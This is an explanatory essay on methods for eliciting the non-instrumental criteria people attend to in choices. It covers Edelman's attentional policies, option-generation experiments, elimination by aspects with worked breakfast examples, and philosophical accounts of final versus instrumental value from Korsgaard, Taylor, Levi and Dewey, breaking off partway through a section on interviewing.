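# Eliciting the Non-Instrumental Criteria People Attend to When Making Choices

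## Criteria, attention and choice

A choice criterion is a feature that a person uses to accept, reject or compare options. Someone who turns down a flat because the kitchen is dark has used light as a criterion. A criterion is instrumental if it matters to the chooser only because it serves a further end, and non-instrumental if it matters at least partly in its own right. Eliciting a person's non-instrumental criteria means finding out what they attended to in a choice, writing it down in words they recognise, and separating what they cared about for its own sake from what they needed for something else.

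Decision researchers, decision analysts and market researchers have methods for parts of the task of eliciting these criteria. In 2021 Joe Edelman sketched a newer method, an interview, which he later developed with colleagues at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group concerned with human values. Edelman starts from attention, and identifies the criteria a person chooses by from what they look for.

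### A breakfast purchase

Edelman gives the example of shopping at the supermarket for the next day's breakfast. He uses four criteria to narrow down his options. He considers cost, because money is tight that month, and how filling each item would be, because he works better after a filling breakfast. He also considers how he would feel in his body after eating, and whether the taste would briefly pull him out of his morning routine.

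An observer could check much of this by following him. She would see him look at the price labels, put back a small item and reach for a bigger one. His attentional path is the sequence of criteria he attends to while finding and comparing items.

He considers much the same things whenever he shops for breakfast, so Edelman calls each of the four an attentional policy, meaning a criterion that a person regularly attends to in a given kind of choice. "Policy" has its everyday sense. A person who takes the bins out on Tuesdays doesn't weigh up the costs and benefits each week. In the same way, a person who looks for kind words when giving feedback doesn't decide afresh each time to look for them.

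A criterion's context is the kind of situation in which a person applies it. In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) gives the example of being open about his feelings. He has a policy of looking for chances to be vulnerable, but not when he gives directions to a stranger or is with his father. Someone who really has such a policy knows when it doesn't apply.

A policy also has to be more specific than the word people usually give for it. Two friends may both claim to value honesty. One attends to what she feels about each topic and lets it show, while the other watches for false impressions his words might leave and prevents them. They will often say different things, so "honesty" is too general to describe either policy.

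Attention is also scarce. Edelman would like his speech to be kind, precise, funny and humble at once, but looking for something witty to say leaves him little attention for the rest. He takes this competition as a sign that the surviving policies reflect real priorities. That seems right for policies that last for years, but less so for a single choice, where a discount sticker can draw a shopper's attention as easily as a settled priority can. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) redefined attentional policies as the criteria a person pays attention to when making a choice, without requiring that the person do so regularly. The older definition is safer, because a shopper who reads the fibre content once, when a friend has just mentioned it, has used a criterion without having a policy.

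### What the purchase leaves out

Economists often work with revealed preference, a ranking of options that they infer from what a person chose. If the shopper buys porridge when mango and pastry are also on the shelf, they infer that he prefers porridge to both. Edelman grants that the approach has large advantages. It covers nearly every domain of life, captures the trade-offs people really make, doesn't require people to be articulate, and uses records such as purchase histories and votes.

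But the inference depends on an assumption about the option set, meaning the options a person considers rather than all those available. Studies of cereal purchases commonly treat every cereal on the market as part of the set, but shoppers compare only a handful. If someone never thought of having mango, his choice of porridge is no evidence of how he ranks the two.

Edelman describes choice in two stages, using the example of making a witty remark to colleagues. At a time he labels t0, he decides to put his attention into finding witty things to say. He tries out phrases in his head and checks the conversation for openings, which produces the candidates he chooses from later. At t1, he picks one remark over another, or over saying nothing. Edelman thinks we learn more about him from the decision at t0 than from the one at t1.

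The breakfast case works the same way, though the gap between the stages can vary a lot. He may have started attending to cost when he walked into the shop and remembered his bank balance, but he started attending to how he feels after eating years before. Two shoppers might both leave with a banana. One looked for cheap things and considered oats, white bread and bananas. The other looked for pleasure and considered mango, pastry and bananas. Their receipts would be identical, but the options they considered reflect the different criteria we want to elicit.

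### Search, and where options come from

The idea that people encounter their options one at a time is old. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued in the 1950s that people with limited time and mental capacity don't compare every option with every other. They often "satisfice", taking the first option that meets some threshold of acceptability. More generally, theorists of sequential search study people who find an option, judge it, and then either accept it or keep looking.

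This matters for criteria because each rejection along the way is a small decision made for its own reason. A shopper who picks up the pastry, puts it back and moves on to the porridge has made at least two decisions and can be asked about both. Klingefjord and colleagues build on this by treating a choice as a series of smaller decisions, each of which admits or excludes an option by some criterion, so that a record of the path of attention is also a record of criteria. This is a plausible inference from theories of search, but it holds only if the person attended to the thing that made the difference.

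Search theories don't explain where options come from, as Smaldino and Richerson (2012) point out in *The Origins of Options*. Search models handle well a mouse's decision whether to settle for the best nest site so far or go on looking, but they take for granted that the mouse knows how to look, including where in the field to go next. Similarly, they leave unexplained why a person who walks into a restaurant doesn't consider bursting into song, tap-dancing on a table or taking a nap on the floor. Smaldino and Richerson reserve the word "option" for behaviours that someone actually considers, consciously or not, and they complain that researchers nearly always give participants a ready-made set and so never see the set form. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, made a similar case and argued that coming up with options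 is a distinct part of deciding.

Smaldino and Richerson argue that goals help determine which options people consider, but that even a single well-defined goal doesn't fully determine them. Perception, memory, mood, personality and cultural habits also contribute. Attentional policies probably do too, since a person on the lookout for witty remarks knows where to look. Experiments are needed to test whether the criteria people bring to a choice affect the options they consider.

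### What comes to mind and what gets picked

Morris, Phillips and colleagues ran nine experiments for *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (2021), recruiting 5,725 people online and analysing data from 3,972 after exclusions. They distinguished two ways of estimating how good an action is. A person can retrieve a "cached" value, a rough average of how good the action has been in the past, which is quick but ignores anything unusual about the current situation. Or the person can work out a context-specific value by thinking through what would happen now. Steak, for example, might have a high cached value but a low context-specific value when tonight's guest is a vegetarian. The researchers proposed that people use cached value to call up a few candidates and context-specific value to choose among them.

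A simulation showed why this division of labour would make sense. The simulated agent had 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action took one unit and performing one took 25. An agent that evaluated every action could act only once, though it would choose the best action, while an agent that ran on habit could act 41 times but would not choose very well. Unless past value predicted present value perfectly, the agents that collected the most reward used cached value to shortlist between 2 and 12 actions and evaluated only those.

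In the first experiment, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist foods and anything that needs much chewing. They had 30 seconds to say what they would cook for dinner. Afterwards they listed every food that had come to mind, even those they had dismissed at once, and rated each for how much they liked it in general and how well it suited the doctor's orders. The analysis covered 185 people. Of the foods that came to mind, 66% scored above the midpoint for general liking and 13% below it. The split for suitability was much more even, with 49% above and 33% below. By contrast, 85% of the foods people finally chose scored above the midpoint for suitability and about 3% below.

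How much people liked foods in general mostly determined which ones they thought of, while the demands of the evening determined which ones they chose. When Morris and colleagues entered both ratings into one regression, general liking predicted whether a food came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability did (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.16). The same pattern appeared when participants cooked for a friend with similar restrictions. In a third version, participants also reported how often they ate each food, in case habit explained the result better than liking. Frequency had a small effect of its own, but liking still had the largest.

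People have a lifetime of associations with foods, so the team also tested values that participants learned during the experiment. Over 132 trials, participants learned a point value from 1 to 12 for each month of the year. The experimenters then asked them to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and stressed that the old points were irrelevant to this task. Months with high points still came to mind more often, but the effect was small. In the first of these experiments, with 324 people, the fitted coefficient implies that the odds of thinking of a 12-point month were about 1.4 times the odds for a 1-point month. Once a month had come to mind, its old points made no detectable difference to whether the person picked it.

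A later experiment asked some of its 387 participants to name the dinner they would most want someone to cook for them, and others to name the dinner they would least want. People trying to think of bad dinners reported thinking of foods they liked over six times as often as people trying to think of good dinners reported thinking of foods they disliked. A version with months found a difference in the same direction, but the team collected the data in two batches and only one gave a significant result on its own, so they call the finding preliminary.

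All this is good evidence that forming an option set and choosing from it are different processes, as Edelman's account requires. It fits less well with his claim that a policy assembles the option set. The dental patients knew exactly what to look for, but they mostly thought of food they liked and applied their criteria mainly later, when they sorted through those options. An interviewer who infers someone's criteria from the options they considered will therefore pick up some old likings as well. A person's reason for rejecting the pastry is probably better evidence of their criteria than the fact that they thought of it.

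Two points favor Edelman's view. First, Morris and colleagues deliberately separated general liking from present suitability, which go together in most of life. Second, a rule about chewing that someone learned half a minute ago is hardly a policy. A person who has looked for witty remarks for twenty years may well think of them more directly than a participant thinks of dry, seedless dinners, but the experiments did not test this. They also relied on people's memory of what they had considered, although people in a pilot reported more options when they had more time to think, as we would expect if their reports were accurate.

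### Elimination by aspects

The model in *Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) shows precisely how much one could learn from a purchase alone if one knew exactly how the shopper chose. It treats each option as a bundle of aspects, features that an option either has or lacks. The chooser selects an aspect at random, with aspects that have more weight more likely to be selected, and drops every option that lacks it. This repeats until one option is left. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) note that the model is reputed to describe consumer choice more accurately than traditional models do. It is also the simplest formal description of an attentional path.

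Write A for the current option set and u(α) for the weight of aspect α. Let A_α stand for the options in A that have α. The probability of choosing option x from A is then

P(x, A) = Σ u(α) · P(x, A_α) ÷ Σ u(β)

The upper sum runs over the aspects that x has and at least one other option in A lacks. The lower sum runs over every aspect that some options in A have and others lack. An aspect that all the options share can't eliminate anything, so neither sum includes it. With only two options left, the formula reduces to the total weight of the aspects that only x has, divided by the total weight of the aspects that only one of the two options has.

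The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* illustrate the effect of dropping shared aspects with someone who is torn between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome, each worth 1,000. If the Paris trip is offered with an extra dollar, the person will always choose it over the original Paris trip, because the dollar is their only difference. The chance of choosing it over Rome stays at about one half.

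Suppose someone is choosing between three breakfasts. Porridge is cheap, filling and leaves them feeling good afterwards. Mango is tasty and leaves them feeling good. Pastry is tasty and filling. In this example, cost has a weight of 0.4 and the other three aspects have weights of 0.2 each.

The shopper starts with cost with probability 0.4, which leaves only porridge. He starts with filling with probability 0.2, which eliminates mango. Of the remaining criteria, only porridge meets cost and feeling good (0.6 together) and only pastry meets taste (0.2), so he chooses porridge with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If he starts with feeling good, he eliminates pastry and chooses porridge over mango with probability 0.75, by the same calculation. If he starts with taste, he eliminates porridge and is equally likely to choose mango or pastry. Porridge therefore has a total probability of 0.4 + 0.15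 + 0.15 = 0.70, and mango and pastry each have 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.

Suppose that he comes home with porridge. Five different attentional paths could have led there.

| Aspects in the order they came up | Probability | Share of porridge purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.40 | 57% |
| Filling, then cost | 0.10 | 14% |
| Feels good, then cost | 0.10 | 14% |
| Filling, then feels good | 0.05 | 7% |
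| Feels good, then filling | 0.05 | 7% |

In 43% of his porridge purchases (0.30 out of 0.70), he began with a criterion other than cost. An onlooker who knew all the weights and guessed "he was looking for something cheap" would be wrong about his first criterion nearly half the time. He did consider cost at some point in six out of seven porridge purchases. In the seventh, cost played no part, and he bought porridge, the cheapest breakfast, because it was filling and easy on his stomach.

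We could watch him buy from this shelf for months and still not know which aspects he attends to. A second shopper, for whom each breakfast has a single attraction that the other two lack, with weights of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, would buy each breakfast exactly as often as he does. If the pastry were removed, he would pick porridge over mango 75% of the time, and she would do so 82% of the time. An experimenter who kept changing the shelf could therefore learn something about the aspects, but only with a great many purchases and a good guess about which aspects to look for. *Elimination by (Endogenous) Aspects*, a later treatment of the model, assumes that nobody observes the aspects directly.

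Even the way a person chooses is hard to infer from their purchases. *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, by Kohli and Jedidi, derives the same model by supposing that each aspect has a utility that varies at random. Purchase frequencies alone therefore can't show whether the shopper is eliminating options or maximising a utility that fluctuates. Nor can a choice reveal a criterion that every option meets, however much it matters to him. If all three breakfasts are vegetarian, his purchases from this shelf won't show that he would never consider one that wasn't.

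### Preferences that depend on what counts

In Tversky's model, aspects come up one at a time, by chance. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who study rational choice, drop the sequence and ask where a stable ranking comes from. In *Where do preferences come from?* (2013), they propose that a person's preferences depend on which properties of the options are motivationally salient, meaning that they motivate that person at the time.

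A person has a set M of salient properties and a weighing relation that ranks combinations of properties. Given M, the person prefers x to y exactly when the weighing relation ranks x's salient properties above y's. Two conditions characterise this idea: options with the same salient properties must tie, and the ranking of x against y must not change when new properties become salient that neither x nor y has.

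Suppose a shopper choosing among the three breakfasts always thinks it better to have more of the four good properties than fewer. When only cost is salient, he ranks porridge first, and mango and pastry tie. When taste and feeling good are salient, he ranks mango first, because it alone has both. He has stopped thinking about money, perhaps because it is payday, and now prefers mango to porridge even though his weighing relation hasn't changed.

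Dietrich and List can say that the buyer's judgement of what is better than what stayed the same while the salient properties changed with the context. An economist who saw both purchases might instead conclude that his tastes are unstable. But Dietrich and List still face the identification problem, because porridge also comes first when filling and feeling good are the salient properties and cost isn't. Finding out which properties were salient on a given morning requires evidence beyond the purchase.

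### Choosing without valuing

Everything so far assumes that the shopper evaluates something. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that people do this as routinely as neuroscientists of choice have supposed. They argue against the theory that the brain assigns each option a number on a single scale, a "common currency", and then compares the numbers. They think people often learn action policies directly, which are sets of tendencies to do one thing rather than another.

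They illustrate this with a learner whose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. One standard learning algorithm strengthens actions that turn out better than expected and weakens those that turn out worse. It can end with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The learner then always takes the third action, which is one of the two best, but the weights don't show that the fourth was equally good or that the second was better than the first.

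In one cited experiment, people learned about pairs of options. Some pairs sometimes gave a reward, and others sometimes brought a punishment. Participants later had to choose between the worse option of a rewarding pair and the better option of a punishing pair, and they tended to choose the latter. This makes sense if they had learned which option to take and which to leave in each pair, but not if they had learned what each option was worth.

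Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that such learners do use value, but earlier, when the rewards they accumulate over experience determine how much each tendency changes. Those rewards are added up on one scale for food, safety and everything else. Similarly, he argues that people learn from experience which shortcuts, such as elimination by aspects, work well for which kinds of problem. But he concedes that a person isn't comparing the options by their overall value while applying a shortcut.

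Much of this dispute doesn't matter for finding out people's criteria, because people can use criteria without converting them to a common currency. Elimination by aspects, for example, uses criteria without ever giving an option a total score, and Hayden and Niv count such shortcuts in favour of their view. They also report that when people in laboratory studies can decide which facts to uncover, they tend to look at one attribute across all the options before moving on to the next, as someone who chooses by criteria would.

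The hard case is the action policy proper. Smaldino and Richerson describe a regular who goes to his favourite breakfast place and orders the usual without opening the menu. He has one option and attends to nothing that would count as a criterion. If asked why he chose it, he may well give a reason, but that reason needn't have influenced his order that morning. On Edelman's account, one should ask him about the earlier time when he first settled on that breakfast or started caring about whatever led him to it. This works if there was such a time and he remembers it. If the habit grew a little with each good breakfast, there may never have been a moment when he decided what to look for.

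## What makes a criterion non-instrumental

Suppose an interviewer has learned that the supermarket shopper attended to cost, how filling each item was, taste, and how he would feel afterwards. She still has to work out which of these criteria are non-instrumental. Edelman sorts his own breakfast criteria by asking whether his life would seem poorer if he never attended to them. He thinks it would if he never attended to taste or the feeling in his body, but not if he never attended to cost or how filling the food was. Few people would disagree with him about cost. Taste is less clear, because a sceptic could say that he wants tasty food only for the pleasure it gives him, which would make taste instrumental too.

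### Two distinctions in goodness

Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that the proper opposite of "instrumental" is "final", and that people who use "intrinsic" instead, as is common, run two distinctions together. The first is between ends and means. We value an end, or final good, for its own sake, and a means for the sake of something else. The second is about where a thing's goodness comes from. Something intrinsically good has its goodness in itself, while something extrinsically good gets it from elsewhere.

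People can value something for its own sake because of properties that are not internal to it. Mementos are the simplest example. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) points out that people value mementos for connecting them to someone they care about, and value that connection in its own right. A grandmother's ring may be physically identical to one in a shop window. Its owner isn't using it to get anything, but she values it for its history, which is not an internal property of the ring. This contradicts the traditional view, which Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) describe in *A Distinction in Value*, that valuing something for its own sake is the same as valuing it for its internal properties.

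Korsgaard also warns that people who conflate the two distinctions will conclude that anything whose goodness depends on its being pleasant is a mere means to pleasure. The sceptic makes this mistake about taste. If a mango would be worth nothing to the shopper unless he could enjoy it, its value depends on something outside the mango and is therefore extrinsic. But he doesn't necessarily use the mango to produce pleasure, as he might use a pill. He may care about tasting mango for its own sake, even if he cares only because he enjoys it.

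Whether the shopper's caring about taste makes it good is a further question. Korsgaard's *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value* contrasts subjectivist, objectivist and rationalist accounts of the goodness of ends. Subjectivists explain this goodness by some psychological state, while objectivists such as G. E. Moore think it is a property of the ends themselves. An interviewer doesn't need to settle this dispute to find out whether the shopper values taste for its own sake, because he can value it that way whether or not it is really good.

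Klingefjord and colleagues don't keep the two distinctions apart. They count a criterion as a value only if it contains something the chooser finds "intrinsically beautiful, good, or true", and they add in a footnote that these distinctions are a bit vague and that they can't defend them properly there. "Intrinsically" is the wrong word, because they want to capture what people cherish, and people can cherish a thing for its history. Someone might pick a restaurant because he and his wife first met there, and an identical room next door wouldn't do.

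### Means, conditions and parts

Their example is also about a restaurant, where you want to reconnect with a dear friend. You want the place to be open and to allow intimacy, but they say that only intimacy counts as a value.

Suppose you also want a restaurant near the station, so that your friend gets there sooner. Nearness is a mere means. It helps bring about something you want, and you would drop it if your friend decided to come by car. The restaurant being open is better described as an enabling condition. It allows the evening to happen but doesn't itself bring you and your friend closer, and a restaurant that stays open until four in the morning is no better for the purpose than one that closes at midnight. Both criteria are instrumental, but people tend to forget enabling conditions when they list their reasons, because every option they seriously considered met them.

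Intimacy is different from both, because talking closely with an old friend is a large part of reconnecting rather than a step that later produces it.

J. L. Ackrill used this relation between part and whole to solve a puzzle about Aristotle in his lecture *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* (1974). Aristotle holds that we choose honour, pleasure and virtue for themselves and also for the sake of eudaimonia, the flourishing life. This looks inconsistent if "for the sake of" always means "as a means to", but Ackrill replied that it can also relate a part to a whole. A golfer putts for the sake of playing golf, but putting is part of playing, unlike buying a club, which is a means to it. Likewise, she may play golf for the sake of a good holiday when the golf is part of that holiday rather than a means to a later one. Other scholars, including Richard Kraut, reject this reading of Aristotle, but the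 relation exists whether or not he had it in mind.

People can also value one thing both as a means and as an end. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon gives health and sight as examples. Korsgaard gives a more awkward example, a beautifully enamelled frying pan. Its owner may love it for itself, but only if she can cook with it. If the handle fell off, she might throw the pan away, and someone watching might wrongly conclude that she had only ever cared about frying.

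Being a part isn't enough to make something matter in its own right, though. Putting is part of golf even for a golfer who hates it. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* separates whether we value a thing for its own sake from whether it is our ultimate concern or contributes value to something larger. A part can matter to someone only because the whole does. Watching the road is arguably part of driving well, but most people do it only to arrive alive. So a part-whole account needs a way to tell which wholes count.

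A criterion's category can also depend on how the person sees it. One diner wants a quiet restaurant because noise would stop the conversation, so for him quiet is an enabling condition. Another thinks of sitting quietly together as part of the closeness he is hoping for. Both would tell an interviewer that they wanted somewhere quiet.

### Strong and weak evaluation

Klingefjord and colleagues define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". They attribute this definition to the philosopher Charles Taylor, citing his 1977 essay *What is human agency?*, but Taylor draws the distinction differently.

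Taylor begins with Harry Frankfurt's notion of a second-order desire, which is a desire to have or not to have a certain desire, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. Frankfurt thought that the capacity for such desires sets persons apart from other agents. As Meijer (2018) explains in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, Taylor then distinguishes two ways in which people evaluate their desires. In weak evaluation, a person weighs desires without asking what they are worth, perhaps to find the more convenient one or a way to satisfy both. In strong evaluation, the person classes them as higher or lower, noble or base, profound or superficial.

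Meijer illustrates this with a day at the beach. If I choose vanilla ice cream over strawberry, I do so because I feel like vanilla, not because I think it's worthier. If I see a child drowning while I eat it, I think saving the child is worthier than finishing my ice cream. The two cases also differ if the desire goes away. If I no longer feel like vanilla, having liked it yesterday gives me no reason to choose it today. If I stopped caring about people drowning, I couldn't dismiss the change as easily, and it would probably frighten me.

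People who prefer one cake to another usually want the cake for its own sake, so their preference is non-instrumental, but it is only weakly evaluated. The same can also be true of choices that are less trivial and that the chooser can say more about. Taylor describes someone choosing between a holiday in the north, with its wild beauty, and one in the south, with its lush landscape and swimming. She can explain what attracts her to each, and neither attraction is a means to anything else. But she may go south simply because she feels like it, and she needn't think less of people who go north.

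"Not merely instrumental" is therefore too broad to be Taylor's definition. Klingefjord and colleagues narrow it by adding that the chooser must want to uphold, honour or cherish something, and when they later define a meaningful choice, they list Taylor's contrasts almost word for word. A liking for éclairs fits their definition but not their explanation of it, which seems closer to what they want. In a later paper, *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want models of value that separate love and responsibility from tastes, fleeting fads and addictions. Excluding instrumental criteria won't do that, since many tastes aren't instrumental.

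Requiring strong evaluation in Taylor's full sense would be too strict. In his later book *Sources of the Self*, as Meijer quotes it, Taylor says that the relevant distinctions "stand independent" of our desires and choices and supply standards for judging them. Edelman's shopper thinks moments of delight in food are part of his own best life, but he needn't think they are part of everyone's, or that a person who eats without noticing is base. His criterion lies somewhere between a taste for éclairs and the demand to save a drowning child, and much of what people care about in ordinary choices probably lies there too.

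Taylor also holds that strong evaluation is essential to being a full human agent. Owen Flanagan and Paul Johnston have offered counterexamples, and Laitinen's *Human agents as strong evaluators* defends Taylor against them. If Taylor is wrong, an interviewer will meet people whose non-instrumental criteria are all just matters of what they like, and if she presses them for something nobler, they may well invent it.

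### Edelman's constitutive judgement

Edelman (2021) tries to distinguish non-instrumental criteria from instrumental ones by how someone comes to adopt an attentional policy. He compares three cases. In the first, he watches the road while driving because he doesn't want to crash. In the second, he speaks carefully at work because his boss fires anyone who speaks imprecisely. In the third, he has decided to be more honest with his friends. He had recently told a friend about a struggle, and since then the relationship has felt closer and stronger, he has found it easier to think of what to say, and the friend has been unexpectedly helpful.

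He can name benefits in every case, but he reasons from them differently. He takes the benefits of watching the road and speaking carefully as showing that these policies are prudent or necessary. Edelman calls this an instrumental judgement, which rests on claims about cause and effect. He takes the benefits of honesty as evidence for a larger conclusion, that honesty is constitutive of good relationships. This is a constitutive judgement, which Edelman describes as a part-whole claim. To make one, people ask whether one thing is impossible without another, whether it would be lesser without it, and whether some kinds of wholeness appear only when the two come together. Policies that a person adopts in this way are constitutive attentional policies, or CAPs.

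An instrumental judgement needs a fairly complete account of costs and benefits. If the boss retires, the reason for speaking carefully no longer applies. A constitutive judgement can hold despite many bad outcomes. If one friend takes honesty badly, Edelman needn't give it up. He would reconsider only if he came to think he had misread the whole pattern.

Edelman's example from work shows that a person may come to depend very little on the benefits that first persuaded him to adopt a criterion. He used to choose colleagues for their brilliance, efficacy and sense of play. Then he noticed that he and one colleague were excited about taking part in the same long-term trends, and he began to look for this shared excitement first. His teams now seem more likely to stay together, and they have new kinds of conversation. But he says he would keep hiring this way even if he knew his teams wouldn't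 last any longer.

Edelman suggests that people make constitutive judgements because it saves them the effort of comparing costs and benefits every time. Someone who has decided that honesty belongs in friendship doesn't have to decide again with each friend. This is true, but it doesn't distinguish non-instrumental criteria from instrumental ones, because drivers don't recalculate the value of watching the road at every bend either.

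The central claim has a more serious problem. Edelman says that honesty is constitutive of good relationships "or at least naturally goes together with them", and he treats a part-whole claim and "a claim to synergy" as much the same. But two things can go together without one being part of the other, as smoke and fire do. If honesty goes with good friendships because it produces trust, and trust keeps friends together, then the link is causal. To be constitutive in a stricter sense, honesty would have to be part of what a good friendship is, so that a friendship with a lot of concealment would be worse even if nobody ever found out. Many people believe this about friendship, and they can learn it from experience, as Edelman did, since opening up to a friend may show them what closeness consists of as well as what it leads to.

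Klingefjord and colleagues (2024) call a criterion constitutive when the person considers attending to it to be "part of living well". Being part of a narrower activity is not enough, so watching the road does not qualify just because it is part of good driving. In 2025, Edelman and colleagues described the view as treating values as choice criteria constitutive of living well, and gave "acquiring wealth" as an example of what to leave out.

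But the 2024 wording has a drawback, because it depends on how the person values the attending, not the thing attended to. Suppose a father at a playground keeps checking whether the climbing frame is safe. His daughter's safety matters to him for its own sake, but he may find the checking a nuisance and be happy to leave it to someone he trusted. He then has no CAP here under the 2024 definition, although he is protecting one of the things he cares about most. Klingefjord and colleagues could fairly answer that his criterion is really the state of the climbing frame, which is only a means to her safety. But then a list of his CAPs won't include her safety unless he also attends to her in some way that he wouldn't want to hand over.

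### What Velleman and Chang add

Edelman borrows from J. David Velleman the idea that people use their understanding of themselves to choose. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman argues that we want to make sense to ourselves, so we tend to do what we would find intelligible given who we think we are. A woman who thinks of herself as frank has a reason to speak up in a meeting, because staying silent would puzzle her. Frankness can therefore guide her as a criterion regardless of what speaking up achieves. One could object that she is using frankness as a means to self-understanding. The likely reply is that understanding herself as frank consists partly in acting frankly, which is Ackrill's relation again.

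In 2025, Edelman and colleagues credited Velleman with a different idea, that values are patterns of goodness which people abstract from many standpoints. Honesty tends to be useful to different people across times and settings, so people come to recognise it as a value, while something that helps only in one situation does not become one. This may well explain how honesty became a value, but because the explanation relies on usefulness, it doesn't by itself show that anyone now cares about honesty for its own sake.

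In *All Things Considered* (2004), Ruth Chang asks how anyone can weigh considerations as different as morality and self-interest. She answers that a more comprehensive value, often one we have no name for, includes both and determines how much each matters in the case at hand. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone torn between honesty and tact. She finds that what she cares about is respect for the person she is talking to, which includes both honesty and tact, and she can then judge when to be blunt.

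Klingefjord and colleagues go further, saying that Chang and the philosopher Isaac Levi put definitions like theirs on "sound mathematical foundations" and showed how to calculate preferences from values. This is hard to accept as a description of Chang's work. She doesn't offer a procedure for calculating anything, and she is best known for arguing that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. Her evidence is that slightly improving one option often doesn't make it better than the other, as with the extra dollar on the trip to Paris. If the two had been equal, the improvement would have made that option better.

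In *Hard Choices* (1986), Levi gives a mathematical account of choice for people who hold several values and haven't decided how much each should count. Every way of weighting the values is permissible for them, and an option is admissible if it comes out best on at least one permissible weighting. Suppose you score three restaurants out of 10 for intimacy and for food, and let w be the weight on intimacy, anywhere from 0 to 1.

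| Restaurant | Intimacy | Food | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bistro | 10 | 4 | 4 + 6w |
| Grill | 4 | 10 | 10 − 6w |
| Café | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The bistro comes first when w is above one half, and the grill comes first when w is below one half. Where they tie, both score 7, which is still more than the café scores, so the café never comes first and isn't admissible. If the grill is closed, the café beats the bistro when w is below one sixth, so it becomes admissible. If only the bistro is closed, the café is also admissible, because it beats the grill when w is above five sixths.

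No single ranking of the three restaurants could produce this pattern, because a café ranked at least as high as both the bistro and the grill would be an acceptable choice from all three. Levi's method therefore identifies which options your values permit, but it doesn't give you a preference until you settle on a weight. It also takes the scores as given and would work just as well for cost and fillingness, so it can't help separate non-instrumental criteria from the rest. Dietrich and List's model is closer to what Klingefjord and colleagues describe, but it also requires a weighing relation, which a list of someone's values doesn't contain.

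### Can ends and means be separated?

John Dewey thought philosophers had made too much of the difference between ends and means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argues that the two form a continuum. We judge an end partly by what it takes to reach it, and once we reach it, it becomes a condition of whatever we do next. Dewey retells Charles Lamb's story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, and the owners burn their fingers on the meat, lick them, and find the taste delicious. From then on, they build houses, shut pigs inside, and burn the houses down. Dewey says this would not be absurd if the value of the pork's taste were independent of the means of getting it.

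Dewey is right that people value ends in light of what it takes to get them. But the owners can still want the pork for its own sake, on condition that they don't lose a house to get it, just as the cook loved her pan on condition that it worked. Dewey's argument does count against treating "end" and "means" as permanent labels for particular values, as Milton Rokeach's survey does with its separate lists of terminal and instrumental values. A person may pursue the same thing as a means at one time and as an end at another.

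Edelman once had similar doubts. In *Two Things Oft Called Values*, an early draft for his online textbook *Values-Based Data Science & Design*, he tells a story about a man who hasn't been honest with a friend and feels bad about it. On Monday the man meets the friend and tries to be honest, to feel better and ease the tension between them. He notices many unexpected benefits. By Tuesday he has decided to be honest in all his relationships, and finds it hard to imagine a good life without honesty between friends.

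Edelman said that the man's honesty had a focused purpose on Monday, whereas on Tuesday he was honest for many diffuse benefits and wasn't keeping track of any of them. Edelman called policies of the second sort diffusely beneficial. He preferred this account to the more obvious one, that honesty was an instrumental value on Monday and an intrinsic one on Tuesday, because he doubted that the two "can be systematically separated". He applied the same idea to Andrew, who starts being honest to save democracy from a culture of lies. Andrew's reasons are "pointy" at first, since they all depend on one imagined future. Once he has lived honestly for a while they are "round", and he may feel that he has barely begun to discover them.

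How diffuse a criterion's benefits are doesn't determine whether it is non-instrumental, although an interviewer could easily test for diffuseness by asking people for their reasons and counting them. Money has very diffuse benefits, and most people don't keep track of them all, yet it is the standard example of something we want only as a means. A man who visits his grandmother every Sunday, on the other hand, may have only one reason, that he loves her, and he isn't visiting her as a means to anything.

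The constitutive account handles both cases. Hardly anyone thinks having money is itself part of living well, even though it pays for many good things, but the grandson may well think seeing his grandmother is. So the account defines the difference between the two kinds of criterion, a task abandoned in the draft. It is less useful for telling them apart. In his 2021 explanation of how to recognise a CAP, Edelman still looks first for diffuse, unconnected reasons from the person. He reports that his signs almost always coincide, but he offers no data, and anyone relying on diffuse reasons could take a general liking for money to be a value.

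The account also doesn't show that every policy is purely constitutive or purely instrumental. Even on Monday, the man wanted to clear the air with a friend he had been avoiding. Being honest with him was plausibly part of being his friend, and it also made the man feel better. If he saw it both ways, his honesty was already partly an end before he noticed any of the benefits that later persuaded him. The 2021 paper would have to classify his policy as one or the other. The phrase "not merely instrumental" is better here because it requires only that honesty matter to him partly for its own sake.

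His answers to hypothetical questions may not settle it either. He might say that he would not be honest if it did nothing for his friendships. This could mean that he only ever valued honesty as a tool, or that he values it as a part of friendship and sees no point in it without the friendship.

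## Interviewing someone about a choice they made

An interviewer has to draw out a person's criteria, like the shopper's four for breakfast, through conversation. Asking "What do you value?" usually fails. Klingefjord and colleagues report that people aren't used to describing their values as things they attend to, and tend to answer with goals, norms, rules or slogans. For example, someone who recently picked a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might answer "loyalty". Restaurants don't offer loyalty, so the answer doesn't explain why she chose that one over another.

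### Why general questions get general answers

Part of the trouble is that the word "values" has several meanings. Edelman points out that people use it for things that feel right and meaningful to do, such as being vulnerable, but also for political causes, standards they push others to meet, and visions of how everyone should live. If you ask a father about his values, he may tell you how fathers ought to behave instead of what he looks for when his own son comes home upset.

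A general question also gives people no particular choice to remember. They have to sum up thousands of choices at once, and the summaries that come to mind most easily are probably ones they have heard or said before.

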